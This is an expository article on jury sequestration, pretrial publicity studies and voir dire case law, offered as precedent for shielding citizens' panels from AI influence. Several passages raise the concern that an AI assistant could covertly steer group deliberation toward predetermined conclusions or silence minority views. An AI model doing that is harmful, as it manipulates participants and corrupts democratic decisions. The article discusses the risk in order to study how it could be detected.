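# Jury sequestration and pretrial publicity research as precedents for isolating deliberators from AI

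## Juries, outside information and panels that deliberate without AI

A trial jury is a group of ordinary citizens who hear the evidence in a legal case and decide what happened. Juries are found mostly in common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's. Courts there have long tried to stop jurors from basing a verdict on what they read in a newspaper or heard from a neighbour. Judges question jurors before the trial and instruct them during it, and sometimes delay the trial or move it to another town. In rare cases they sequester the jurors, keeping them together and away from outside contact and media, usually in a hotel. Psychologists and court researchers have studied most of these measures, so there is a fair amount of evidence about how well they work.

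Organisers of citizens' panels now face a related problem. Some use AI systems to help citizens deliberate about policy, and measuring the AI's effect requires a second group that deliberates without it. Members of that group still read news, search the web and talk to friends, and AI systems now write or select some of what they encounter. The courts' experience with jurors may help organisers protect such a group from outside influence, though it is less clear how much of that experience applies to panels.

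### How a jury reaches its verdict

Jury selection varies between countries and American states, but the U.S. federal courts follow the usual pattern. According to the U.S. Courts' *Juror Selection Process*, each court draws names at random from voter lists, and also uses other lists, such as those of licensed drivers, where voter lists alone would not give a representative cross-section of the community. The people drawn complete a questionnaire about their qualifications. Some later receive a summons, and when a trial needs a jury, a group of those who reported goes to the courtroom for questioning.

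This questioning, called voir dire, is meant to find and remove people who cannot be impartial. According to the *Handbook for Trial Jurors* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, the court wants to know whether anyone has a personal interest in the case, knows the parties, lawyers or witnesses, or holds a prejudice that might affect the verdict. Anyone who already knows something about the case should tell the judge. Either side may challenge any number of people for cause, and the judge decides whether the cause is good enough. Each side also has a fixed number of peremptory challenges, which require no reason.

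The remaining jurors take an oath to decide the case on the law and the evidence. In Ohio, the Montgomery County Common Pleas Court also has jurors promise to hear all the evidence before they make up their minds. The lawyers then make opening statements, call witnesses, cross-examine the other side's witnesses and give closing arguments. After that, the judge instructs the jury on what the law requires, for instance that a defendant must have known they were committing a crime, and the jury decides whether the evidence shows that this defendant knew.

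Jurors deliberate in private. According to the Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Steps in a Jury Trial*, they may speak to nobody outside the room except the judge during deliberation. A foreperson presides, and in a federal criminal case all the jurors must agree on the verdict. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *How a jury trial works* describes much the same sequence of evidence, closing speeches, judge's summary and private discussion.

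All of these measures are based on the premise that jurors decide on what they heard in the courtroom. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner v. State of Louisiana* (1965) gives the constitutional reason. Evidence against a defendant has to come from the witness stand in public, because only there can the defendant confront and cross-examine the witness with a lawyer's help. The *Handbook for Trial Jurors* adds practical reasons. Information from a private source may be half true, biased or irrelevant, and fairness requires that the parties know about every fact that matters and have a chance to comment on it. The handbook also warns that a juror may find it hard to keep court testimony and outside reports apart in memory. Psychologists call it a source-memory error when a person remembers information but misattributes its source, as when a juror recalls a news claim as trial evidence.

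Jurors should use "all the experience, common sense and common knowledge they possess", according to the booklet, and are barred only from using private sources of information. This distinction works in court because most of what a juror knows about the world has nothing to do with the defendant. It is harder to draw for a panel that deliberates about public policy or moral values, where members rely mostly on general knowledge and general attitudes.

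### The safeguards, in the order a trial uses them

Pretrial publicity is news, social media or other public information about a case that reaches potential jurors before trial. The standard list of remedies for it comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Nebraska Press Assn. v. Stuart* (1976), which struck down an order forbidding the press to report a murder suspect's confessions.

A continuance postpones the trial to let publicity fade. A Texas judge granted one in the case behind *Estes v. Texas* (1965), in which the U.S. Supreme Court noted that press clippings about the case filled 11 volumes. A change of venue moves the trial to a place where fewer people have heard about the case. Voir dire then screens out prospective jurors who have already settled on guilt or innocence. Judges instruct the chosen jurors to avoid coverage, which the Oregon Judicial Department says includes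 internet information, texts and social media. If coverage reaches them anyway, judges can instruct them to disregard it. The last measure is sequestration. Partial sequestration, a milder form, supervises jurors during the court day or only during deliberations and lets them sleep at home. Welty's *Jury Sequestration* describes full sequestration as rare and expensive.

Only some of these measures address what jurors already know when they arrive. The Court acknowledged in the Nebraska case that sequestration "insulates jurors only after they are sworn", although it thought that isolation also helps the effects of earlier publicity fade. The remaining option is to stop the information at its source, but the Court doubted that this would have worked. The crime took place in a community of 850 people, and a court cannot forbid a whole community to talk. Even without news stories, rumours would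 have spread by word of mouth and might have done more damage than accurate reporting.

### What an AI-free panel is for

An AI-free panel is a group of people who deliberate without AI help so that researchers can compare their conclusions with those of AI-assisted groups. The obvious model is the citizens' assembly or citizen jury, in which organisers select members of the public, largely by lot, to learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that such bodies are exceptionally well suited to working out what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values. These questions have no agreed correct answers, so if an AI system pushes a group towards one view of acceptable risk, researchers cannot detect the influence by checking whether the group's answer is right. Comparing the group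 with a similar one that had no AI is one of the few remaining ways to detect it.

AI-assisted deliberation already has advocates. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) divides online deliberation into four stages (collecting input, reflection, structured exchange and synthesis) and proposes a role for AI in each, with the AI only supporting human reasoning and the participants reaching the conclusions themselves. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) is also optimistic but raises more concerns about design, since an assistant can lead users to predetermined conclusions or silence minority views. An outside observer may be unable to tell whether a group agreed because the arguments were good or because an assistant steered it.

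Proposals for a panel shielded from AI are hard to find, but studies that compare an AI with people, or people with and without an AI, are easier to find and show how much a comparison group can establish. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a system called the Habermas Machine used participants' opinions and critiques to repeatedly redraft a statement of what the group had in common. Human mediators wrote rival statements. The 5,734 participants preferred the AI's versions, which they rated as clearer, more informative and less biased, and their views often converged after the deliberation. These results are good evidence about which statements people like, but they don't show whether a group would have settled on the same position without AI, which is the question an AI-free panel would address.

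The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) has a cleaner control, though it studies individuals making decisions alone. The team randomly assigned about 2,000 adults in Britain and 2,000 in the United States to four versions of the same tasks. One version had no language model, two offered an assistant called "Pip" that was either easier or harder to reach, and the last combined easy access with replies meant to encourage reflection. Five experiments tested familiar biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, and two more removed the AI to see whether its effects carried over. Those two matter here because people may go on thinking differently after they close the tool. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* makes a related distinction between AI uses that strengthen people's own abilities and uses that replace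 them. Measuring a group's performance after the AI is removed would be one way to tell which had happened.

A control group of this sort goes without AI tools but is still exposed to AI. People use an AI tool deliberately: they open an assistant, ask it something and usually know that a machine replied. Ambient exposure is contact with AI-shaped information through media, searches and other people, without choosing to use an AI tool. AI-shaped information means text, summaries, arguments or framings that an AI system wrote, selected or altered, whether or not the reader knows it. An organiser can ban the tool and collect the phones, but ambient exposure is harder to prevent, like the talk in the Nebraska town.

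Members may also find it hard to report their exposure to AI. The Psychologist describes an older experiment in which people read pairs of answers to moral questions, one by a human and one by an AI, without knowing that a machine had written any of them. They strongly preferred the AI's answers and were more likely to agree with them. Someone could pick up a moral argument from AI writing without realising it, and then honestly tell a panel's organisers that they never use AI.

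The unassisted group's conclusions are not a standard of correctness. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an essay on how humanity might reason its way to better values, lists flattery and plausible-sounding philosophical arguments among the things that easily lead people astray, and notes that people can also go wrong without anyone's help. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues that the quality of decisions matters more than human input, so handing decisions over to AI systems could be desirable. Someone who accepts that argument would give an AI-free panel no special authority, but would still want to know what people conclude on their own, because the case for a handoff depends on the AI doing better.

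### Four routes of influence

No published work appears to apply jury research to panels that deliberate without AI, so any advice about panels drawn from courtroom findings is an inference. Outside influence may reach panel members before selection, during service, through the official materials or through fellow members. This division is also an inference from the jury research.

The classic problem of pretrial publicity is that it can influence jurors before they are selected. In *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961), as the U.S. Supreme Court later summarised it in *Mu'Min v. Virginia*, news coverage had so tainted the jury pool in a capital case that the defendant was entitled to a trial elsewhere. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the danger was general. He wrote, in a dissent that the Court quoted in *Turner*, that juries are very likely "to be impregnated by the environing atmosphere". The equivalent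 for a panel is a member who has spent two years reading chatbot answers about right and wrong, or articles that a chatbot drafted, before being invited.

In *Turner*, the influence reached jurors during their service, through the arrangements made to seclude them. Louisiana law required the court to seclude jurors in a capital case, so the judge put them in the charge of the sheriff. Two of the deputies who looked after them were also the main prosecution witnesses. For three days these deputies talked freely with the jurors while handling their meals, errands and lodging. There was no proof that anyone had discussed the case, and one justice dissented for that reason, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the association built up the jurors' trust in witnesses whose credibility they had to judge. AI might reach a panel through a facilitator who drafts the morning's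 questions with a chatbot. It might also be used openly. A speech in the SayIt transcript archive describes an event where, after about an hour of discussion in 45 rooms, the organisers used language models to combine people's ideas, and the rooms converged on a core set of proposals. The organisers wanted that step, but it would defeat the purpose of an AI-free panel.

Official materials reach everybody at once and carry the organiser's authority. In a federal trial, the judge's instructions may include a summary of the facts. Jurors must reach their own conclusions whatever the judge thinks of the facts, but someone has still chosen what to include and stress. In a panel described in *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026), Brussels residents deliberated about a speculative AI system for sharing out electricity during brownouts, and the organisers used images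 made with generative AI to support the discussion. Expert evidence can carry AI influence less visibly. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) discloses that its authors used AI to search for and summarise earlier research, polish their prose and help with their code, but developed the ideas and design themselves and checked each source before citing it. A panel briefed with this paper would be reading information shaped by AI, probably in a fairly harmless way, but most briefings include no such disclosure.

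A single member can also carry outside influence to the rest. The *Handbook for Trial Jurors* tells a juror who learns some fact about the case elsewhere to inform the court and never to mention it in the jury room. It also forbids jurors to inspect the scene of an accident on their own. Both rules depend on the juror noticing that the information came from outside, which is easy after visiting an accident scene but much harder with an argument. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that an AI could support participants one-on-one before they meet as a group. If one member of an AI-free panel did this privately the night before, the others would hear the result as a colleague's considered opinion. They might adopt it without having had any contact with AI to report.

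## How much pretrial publicity shifts verdicts

Psychologists have tried since the 1960s to measure how much pretrial publicity changes verdicts. No court would let them show damaging stories to half of a real jury, so they mostly use mock juries, meaning research participants who judge a real or invented case. On average, damaging stories shift mock juries modestly towards conviction. Studies of real trials have less consistent results, and researchers disagree about which kind of evidence to trust more.

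### The standard experiment

Researchers randomly assign participants to read news stories that favour one side of a case, or stories that have nothing to do with it. After a delay, the participants watch a recording of the trial or read a transcript, and then give a verdict. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups' verdicts should be due to the stories rather than to existing differences between people who follow crime news and people who don't.

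The New Republic describes one such experiment by the psychologist Christine Ruva and her colleagues. One group read articles about the case, including a claim that the defendant had a bad temper, and the other read irrelevant articles. Several days later, both groups watched a 30-minute video of the trial, said whether the man was guilty and, if so, recommended a prison sentence. Those who had read the damaging articles were significantly more likely to find him guilty. Publicity affected verdicts in three studies with different delays between the publicity and the trial. The delay was five days in Ruva and McEvoy's *Negative and Positive Pretrial Publicity Affect Juror Memory and Decision Making*, a week in Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough's *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, and an average of nine days in *Trial by Tabloid* (2022).

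Researchers prepare the stories carefully. Wilson and Bornstein (1998), in *Methodological Considerations in Pretrial Publicity Research*, used the real trial of a woman who had stabbed her mother to death, in which the only question was whether the crime was murder or manslaughter. They first asked 22 people to read a summary of the trial and rate 50 invented pieces of evidence by how far each would push them towards a murder verdict. Only items with a clear effect went into the news stories. Some were lurid, such as a report that the defendant had attacked her dead mother's skull with a baseball bat, and others were dry, such as a failed lie detector test. They then tested the stories, without any trial, on 114 other people. Readers of either damaging version rated guilt at 7.45 on a nine-point scale, against 5.39 for readers of a neutral article.

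In the main experiment, 88 psychology students read one of the stories or watched a reporter read it out, then watched a two-hour video of the trial and gave a verdict, all in about three hours. Even after the trial video, the damaging stories pushed their judgments towards murder. The effect did not differ significantly between lurid and dry stories, or between paper and screen.

This procedure selects stories for their power to bias people. The results therefore show the effect that damaging coverage can have on jurors, and an ordinary crime report would probably bias them less.

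### The average effect

*Personal Beliefs and Public Print* (Locatelli, 2011) reports a meta-analysis, which averages results across studies, that Locatelli completed with Fulero and Kluwe using 99 studies of publicity that harmed the defendant. When participants judged guilt before seeing any trial, the average correlation between publicity and guilt was r = .323 across 37 comparisons. When they judged guilt after the trial, the average was r = .163 across 68 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of .118 to .207, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the second correlation. *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?* (Daftary-Kapur and Penrod, 2014) cites an earlier meta-analysis, by Steblay and colleagues (1999), for the conclusion that jurors convict more often after negative publicity than after milder publicity or none.

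The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing whether someone had read the stories would not help predict their verdict, while at 1, everyone who had read them would convict and everyone else would acquit. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in verdicts that publicity accounts for, which is less than 3% for judgments after a trial. Conviction rates give a better sense of the effect's size than this percentage, which makes it seem negligible.

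Suppose that 100 people read damaging stories, another 100 do not, and exactly half of the 200 vote to convict. When both splits are even like this, r equals the difference between the two groups' conviction rates. If r is .16, the rates are .08 above and .08 below one half, so 58% of the readers and 42% of the non-readers convict. The stories therefore add 16 guilty votes for every 100 people who read them.

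The even splits are an assumption, and the gap shrinks if most people vote the same way. When the two groups are equal in size and a proportion p of all participants convict, the difference between the conviction rates is 2r × √(p(1 − p)). For a strong prosecution case in which 90% of participants convict, the gap is roughly 10 points (about 95% versus 85%). The conversion is only approximate for studies in which participants rated guilt on a scale instead of voting.

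With even splits, the average for judgments made before a trial corresponds to conviction rates of about 66% and 34%. Seeing the evidence therefore seems to remove about half of the effect. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from partly different studies.

Effects also vary widely around these averages. Locatelli calculated a prediction interval, the range where the true effect in any one study would usually fall. For judgments after a trial, it runs from −.222 to .550. In the example with even splits, that means anything from a 22-point drop in the conviction rate to a 55-point rise. In her own experiment, damaging publicity helped the defendant with some participants. One group read that he had a criminal record and then received a judge's standard instructions. Compared with people who had read a neutral article, those in this group who strongly believed that a record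 indicates guilt rated him as more guilty, while those who put little weight on a record rated him as less guilty.

Effects after the trial were largest when the evidence was moderately strong. This fits the jury researchers Kalven and Zeisel's 1966 proposal that other influences can affect a verdict when the evidence is evenly balanced but not when it is clear. Effects were also larger in homicide cases than in cases involving sex offences or non-violent crimes. Studies that presented the trial more realistically found smaller effects, which suggests that the average somewhat overstates the effect in court.

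### Publicity for and against each side

Favourable publicity can also move verdicts. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a master's thesis from Purdue University, combines 98 effects. Stories against the defendant were associated with stronger perceptions of guilt, and stories in the defendant's favour with weaker ones. The size of the effect depended on the type of crime, the medium, the delay before participants gave their verdicts and several other features of the studies.

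Two of these features, publication status and what the control group read, affect how far anyone can rely on an average. Journals tend to prefer positive results, so an average of published studies alone may be too high. Locatelli and her colleagues asked researchers for unpublished work partly for this reason. Some control groups read a neutral report of a crime, which tells them that the police have arrested someone, and others read unrelated articles. The same damaging story could therefore seem to have a larger or smaller effect depending on the comparison.

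Publicity can harm either party in a civil trial. In *Pretrial Publicity and Civil Cases*, Bornstein, Whisenhunt and colleagues (2002) gave 72 students a one-page summary of a lawsuit in which a woman blamed a chemical company for her ovarian cancer. Among the 24 who had first read a neutral article, 46% found the company liable. The share was 75% among the 24 who had read that other women with ovarian cancer had sued the company and that an environmental group accused it of a cover-up, and 25% among the 24 who had read about the woman's earlier ovarian problems and her history of fraud.

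The shift against the company was statistically significant, while the shift against the woman fell just short. Publicity had no significant effect on the amount awarded, though only the 35 participants who found the company liable awarded anything. The gaps in verdicts are all much wider than the meta-analytic average. Groups of 24 give imprecise estimates, and a single page of evidence does little to offset a striking news story. The experiment is better evidence that publicity can work against either party than that it typically moves verdicts by 20 or 30 points.

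Content analyses that Locatelli reviews found that coverage of criminal cases mostly favours the prosecution. One of them, which Bornstein and colleagues also cite, examined 14 popular American newspapers over eight weeks and found that they described 27% of the suspects in crime stories prejudicially.

The type of information matters too. Otto, Penrod and Dexter (1994), in *Biasing Impact of Pretrial Publicity on Juror Judgments*, tested which kinds of damaging information still affect judgments after people see the trial evidence. They gave 262 psychology students newspaper articles about a man who had argued with his fiancée outside an apartment building and sworn at the police, then showed them a video of his actual trial for disorderly conduct. Some versions of the article attacked the man's character, and others mentioned a police record or his low-status job. Two more quoted inadmissible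 statements from a neighbour, weak in one version and strong in the other. Some students read an article with nothing negative added, and others saw only the trial.

Information about the man's character influenced the students' initial judgments of guilt especially strongly. The trial evidence weakened this bias but didn't eliminate it. The neighbour's statements also changed the students' first opinion, which then affected how they assessed the evidence. A police record worked differently, by making the man seem more like a criminal in general. In their later summary of this experiment, however, Daftary-Kapur and Penrod say that the evidence weakened only the effect of the character information and left the effects of the other kinds unchanged. The charge was also minor, so the experiment can't show whether a week of testimony in a murder trial would weaken the bias more.

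### From individual jurors to juries

Most of these figures describe individual votes, but a court acts on the verdict of a group, and the effect on group verdicts could be much larger. Kalven and Zeisel found, according to Locatelli, that the majority at the start of deliberation prevailed in over 90% of trials. Suppose that it always prevailed, and that twelve jurors formed their first opinions independently. If each juror had a 58% chance of favouring conviction, about 61% of juries would start with a majority for conviction. If each had a 42% chance, only about 20% would. (The remaining juries would start with a majority for acquittal or an even split.) A 16-point gap between individual jurors would become a gap of more than 40 points between juries.

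This calculation is only an illustration, because publicity rarely reaches every juror equally and jurors may correct each other's mistakes. Experiments also do not consistently show that deliberation amplifies the effect of publicity. Deliberation did not significantly change the size of the effect in Locatelli's meta-analysis, but the Purdue thesis found that effects differed between juries and individual jurors.

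Jury-level results can also be lopsided. The University of South Florida describes an experiment with 96 mock juries, based on the case of a babysitter charged with murdering a nine-month-old boy. Juries whose members had all read stories against the prosecution acquitted every time, while only 38% of those whose members had all read stories against the defendant convicted. The prosecution's case was probably fairly weak, since most juries that had read damaging stories still failed to convict, and a weak case would have made it easier for publicity to produce acquittals than convictions. The juries were also small, with about five members each, based on the 495 participants listed in Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*.

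### A shadow jury for a real trial

Judges have sometimes dismissed this research as artificial. The judge deciding whether to move Timothy McVeigh's trial for the Oklahoma City bombing trusted his own experience as a lawyer and judge more than psychological studies of simulated trials. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod, who describe this episode, tried to answer such objections with a shadow jury, a group of mock jurors who follow a real trial while it is happening.

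They chose the trial of three New York police officers who faced manslaughter charges over the death of Sean Bell. Police had fired 50 shots at Bell's car outside a nightclub the night before his wedding. News coverage was heavy and supported both sides. The defence asked the court to move the trial because of the coverage, and the prosecution replied by pointing to reports that favoured the defence.

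The study took place online, in six sessions over ten weeks. In each session, participants received new testimony, filled in a questionnaire and were told, in the standard wording of New York judges, to avoid coverage of the trial. One group had 115 people in New York City, 85% of whom already knew about the case. Their exposure was natural and had begun 14 months before the trial. The other group had 156 people in Boston, where only 5% had heard of the case. Two weeks before the trial, the researchers gave the Boston group five or ten newspaper articles that favoured either the prosecution or the defence.

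In New York, 72.4% of the participants the researchers classified as biased towards the prosecution found the officers guilty on at least one count, compared with 40.6% of those biased towards the defence. In Boston, the figures were 62.8% after pro-prosecution articles and 40% after pro-defence articles. These gaps are wider than the 16 points in the earlier example partly because they compare opposite slants, whereas the meta-analysis compared damaging publicity with milder publicity or none. The difference between the groups lasted through the evidence, the closing statements and the judge's instructions. *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014), the full journal paper, reports that participants who saw more publicity tended to be more biased.

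The Boston result is better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled what people there read, while New Yorkers chose their own news. Someone who already distrusted the police may have sought out stories that blamed the officers, or remembered them better, so the New York figures could partly reflect attitudes people held before the shooting.

Daftary-Kapur and Penrod conclude that publicity works much the same way in experiments as in ordinary life, because the results in the two cities did not differ significantly. This is encouraging for the experimental method, but samples of this size could easily miss a moderate difference, and the two pro-prosecution figures are almost 10 points apart. Running the whole study online may also have affected the results, since participants' legal decisions in *Trial by Tabloid* differed depending on whether they completed the trial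 phase online or in person. Still, the study avoids several common criticisms because it used members of the community, real news stories and a trial that lasted for weeks.

### What court records show

Those who doubt that publicity biases juries can point to real trials. Bruschke and Loges (1999), in *Relationship between pretrial publicity and trial outcomes*, compared federal first-degree murder cases with different amounts of news coverage. Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, a profile of Bruschke's work, reports that the conviction rate was the same for cases with high publicity as for cases with none, and highest for cases with a little. Among convicted defendants, more publicity was associated with longer sentences.

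A later study of over 800 prosecutions for murder or bank robbery in three large American cities found no link between how much coverage a crime received and whether the trial ended in a conviction, according to Oregon State University. Locatelli notes that about 46% of the murder cases in the first study received no publicity.

These comparisons are more realistic than experiments, but nobody assigned publicity to cases at random. According to Oregon State University, Loges explains the high conviction rate in cases with little coverage by noting that they tend to follow a script, with one story about the crime and another about the arrest. Coverage continues when there is controversy, often about the quality of the evidence.

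If Loges's explanation is right, though, it makes the main result harder to interpret, because cases with doubtful evidence should end in fewer convictions. For example, if 80% of defendants in cases without coverage and 70% in heavily covered cases would be convicted on the evidence alone, and publicity raised the second rate by 10 percentage points, the two rates would be equal and a researcher would see no effect. Equal rates could therefore mean either that publicity did nothing or that it made up for weaker evidence.

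Other differences could hide an effect in the same way. Bruschke suggests that publicity might bring defendants more resources for their case. Courts also take more precautions in famous cases. Loges lists the remedies, from questioning prospective jurors to sequestration, and Bruschke and Loges have argued that remedies that look ineffective when tested one at a time may work in combination. Court records therefore show the effect of publicity after the court's precautions, while most experiments show it with few safeguards or none. Both kinds of evidence could be right if publicity influences unprotected people and courts remove much of that influence.

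Another problem is that Bruschke and Loges measured publicity by counting articles that mentioned the case, without recording whether they were hostile to the defendant. In the experiments, sympathetic coverage lowered conviction rates, so including it in the count would offset some of the effect of hostile coverage.

Another study of real cases reached a different result. According to Locatelli, Devine and colleagues (2009) collected questionnaires from judges, lawyers and jurors in Indiana courts, and the judges reported whether there had been significant publicity. Publicity was significantly related to verdicts even after the researchers accounted for the strength of the evidence. When they divided the cases by strength of evidence, the relationship was significant only in cases of moderate strength, as in the mock-jury experiments. This study addresses the confounding by evidence more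 directly than a comparison of conviction rates does, but it relies on respondents' judgments of how strong a case was, and they may have already known the verdict.

Surveys provide further real-world evidence. In communities awaiting a well-known trial, people who know more about the case are usually more likely to think the defendant guilty. Wilson and Bornstein point out that this correlation does not show that the coverage caused the belief, and that the respondents have not seen a trial, which might change their minds. In one survey that Locatelli reviews, however, people with more media exposure to O.J. Simpson were more likely to believe him innocent, apparently because they felt a personal connection with a celebrity.

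### How far to trust mock juries

In Cal State Fullerton's account, Bruschke also argues that the methodological flaws in experiments all push the measured effect upwards, though he grants that none is serious on its own. Six months to two years often pass between a defendant's first court appearance and the trial, while the delay in experiments is usually days or weeks, so real jurors have more time to forget. He cites a 2002 study in which people read three front-page stories that named a notorious drug dealer 17 times. Two weeks later, only one person could recall the name. He also expects the intense focus on evidence during a trial to override whatever jurors had seen before.

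Pretrial publicity can still influence jurors who have forgotten some of it. They can keep an impression of someone whose name they have forgotten, and hearing the details of the crime at trial may remind them of the stories. In the Sean Bell study, differences between New Yorkers persisted 14 months after the shooting, although people chose which news they followed, so the coverage may not have caused those differences.

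The use of student participants, which critics have also objected to, does not seem to explain the results. Students are common in this kind of research. A review by Brian Bornstein found that 65% of the jury simulations published in the journal *Law and Human Behavior* between 1977 and 1996 used undergraduates. But in 1974, Sue, Smith and Gilbert found no difference in how publicity affected students and members of the community, and the type of sample made no significant difference in Locatelli's meta-analysis.

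Freedman, Martin and Mota suggested in 1998 that researchers might be creating the bias by asking for a verdict before the trial, which participants then felt bound to defend. In one of their experiments, negative publicity raised guilt ratings after the trial only among people who had given an opinion before it. Locatelli tested this idea across all 68 post-trial effects and found that asking beforehand made no difference.

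Short, simplified trials are a more serious concern. In 1996, Freedman and Burke found that people who knew about a case were more likely to believe the defendant was guilty, but this link disappeared after they received a brief summary of the trial. However, the evidence was so weak that only 31% of participants convicted. Honess, Charman and Levi used a much longer simulation in 2003, a six-hour re-enactment of a fraud trial shown over several days. Participants who had recalled emotional news about the case beforehand were still more likely to convict, but those who had recalled factual news were not. Together with the smaller effects in more realistic studies, these results suggest that the average shift in real trials is probably below 16 points, though larger shifts are possible when the evidence is evenly balanced.

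*Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors* (Kerr, 1994) reviews the research and concludes that prejudicial publicity can and does bias verdicts, but that such research cannot prove it will do so in any particular trial.

Most experiments also give every member of a jury the same publicity, which is unlike real life. In *The influence of heterogeneous exposure and pre-deliberation queries on pretrial publicity effects*, Bruschke, Gonis and colleagues (2016) compared juries whose members had all seen the same publicity with juries whose members had seen different publicity. Positive publicity affected conviction rates but negative publicity did not, and the researchers found no effect on how jurors rated the evidence. They think mixed exposure explains the uneven results, and that asking jurors for their opinions before deliberation also played some role. They conclude that their findings do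 not replicate a robust publicity effect, and they describe the earlier literature as roughly evenly divided among studies that show an effect, show none or have mixed results.

Counting studies this way can mislead when the studies are small. If the true correlation is .16, an experiment with 100 participants has only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant effect, and it takes around 300 participants to raise that chance to 80%. We should therefore expect many null results even if the effect is real. The pooled average is better evidence than the count, unless it leaves out a large number of unpublished null results.

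The same arithmetic applies to testing whether shielding a panel from AI makes a difference. Nobody has established how strongly ambient exposure to AI shifts people's views. If the effect were about as large as that of pretrial publicity, a comparison of 50 shielded people with 50 unshielded ones would probably miss it. Detecting it would be even less likely if the members of each group deliberated together, because people who influence one another provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate individuals. Finding no difference between two panels of this size would therefore be weak evidence that shielding is unnecessary.

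## Screening jurors by questioning them, and moving the trial

If damaging coverage makes some people more likely to convict, a court can try to keep them off the jury. Judges and lawyers look for them during voir dire, the questioning of potential jurors before the trial. A judge can also order a change of venue, which moves the trial to another place. American courts rely mostly on voir dire, which depends on jurors to say whether they can be fair. This is a weakness because jurors can sincerely believe they are fair and be wrong. Moving the trial avoids this problem only if people in the new location know less about the case.

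### What the law asks of a juror

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961), jurors may know about a case beforehand, as long as they can set aside any impression or opinion and reach a verdict on the evidence presented in court. The Court thought a stricter standard would be impossible to meet, because an important case interests everyone nearby and hardly any of the people best qualified to serve will have formed no impression of it. The distinction behind this standard goes back at least to Aaron Burr's trial in 1807, when Chief Justice John Marshall contrasted light impressions, which will probably yield to testimony, with strong and deep ones that close the mind to it. Whoever challenges a juror has to show that the juror's opinion is strong enough to count as partiality.

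The Supreme Court threw out Leslie Irvin's conviction. The prosecutor and police around Evansville, Indiana, had announced that he had confessed to six murders. Newspapers that reached about 95% of homes in the county where he stood trial reported the confession, his criminal record and his offer to plead guilty in exchange for a 99-year sentence. Voir dire took about four weeks. Of the 430 people called, the judge excused 268 for having fixed opinions about Irvin's guilt and 103 for objecting to the death penalty. The defence used all 20 of its peremptory challenges, and the state used 10. Eight of the 12 jurors chosen thought Irvin was guilty, and although each of the eight said he could be impartial, the Court gave these promises little weight.

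These figures give a rough idea of what four weeks of questioning achieved. Of the 420 people whom the court asked, 370 had some opinion about Irvin's guilt, ranging from mere suspicion to certainty. If those 370 included everyone the judge excused for a fixed opinion, then 102 of the other 152 people, or 67%, also had an opinion. Eight jurors out of twelve is 67% as well. Voir dire had removed the people with the firmest views, but the final jury was about as opinionated as everyone else who was left. (The comparison is loose, since some of the 102 had only a suspicion, while the eight jurors believed that Irvin was guilty.)

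Before the trial in *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963), local television showed Rideau's filmed confession to the police on three consecutive days. As the Court later explained in *Skilling v. United States*, it regarded the broadcast as his real trial and found a violation of due process without examining the jurors' answers in voir dire. Lawyers call this presumed prejudice, meaning that the coverage was so damaging that a court will not believe jurors who say they can be impartial.

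Later decisions kept the presumption for extreme cases. In *Murphy v. Florida* (1975), the Court explained that exposure to news about a crime does not by itself create the presumption, but that a juror's own assurance of fairness does not settle the matter. *Patton v. Yount* (1984), which the Court discussed at length in *Mu'Min v. Virginia* (1991), concerned jurors who had read about a case in which the press had widely reported the defendant's inadmissible written confessions. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to seat them. It asked whether the jurors' opinions were too fixed for them to judge impartially, and considered it irrelevant whether the community remembered the case. An appeals court may overturn a trial judge's finding on this question only for "manifest error", so the finding usually stands.

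### What a judge has to ask

The constitutional standard does not specify how a judge should find out what a juror thinks. *Mu'Min* was a dispute about content questions, which ask prospective jurors what they have read or heard about the case. Dawud Mu'Min, a prisoner on a work detail, had slipped away during his lunch break and murdered a shop owner. His lawyers gave the judge 47 newspaper articles, some of which reported that he had confessed, was already serving a sentence for another murder and had been denied parole six times.

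Sixteen of the 26 people in the first round of questioning knew something about the case. The judge refused to ask what they knew, but he asked four times, in slightly different words, whether it would prevent them from being impartial. One of the sixteen said it would. He then questioned people in groups of four. Eight of the 12 jurors eventually chosen had heard about the case, roughly the same proportion as in the first round, and none of them admitted to having an opinion.

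The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution did not require content questions. It accepted that they might help, but said that leaving them out violates the Constitution only if it makes the trial fundamentally unfair. The majority also raised practical objections. Jurors who answer in front of one another learn about the news coverage from each other's answers. A written questionnaire avoids this, but the judge cannot watch the juror answer it. The trial judge had also worried that individual interviews might make jurors feel as if they were on trial.

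Under the constitutional standard, a judge who has heard everything a juror remembers about a case must still decide whether to believe the juror's promise to keep an open mind. Standards published by the American Bar Association would instead allow a challenge to any juror who remembered highly significant information, or incriminating information that might be inadmissible, regardless of that promise. A judge applying that rule would still have to find out what the juror had read.

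Justice Thurgood Marshall replied in dissent that a judge cannot assess a juror's promise to be impartial without knowing what the juror has read. He gave the example of a prospective juror in Susan Saxe's trial for murder and bank robbery, who had read about the case but insisted that she was impartial. On further questioning, she said that everybody knew what Saxe had done, and that it was now up to the court to go through the whole trial and see whether Saxe was guilty. She was apparently sincere but had misunderstood what impartiality meant. The court excused her, but would probably have let her serve if it had asked only whether she could be fair.

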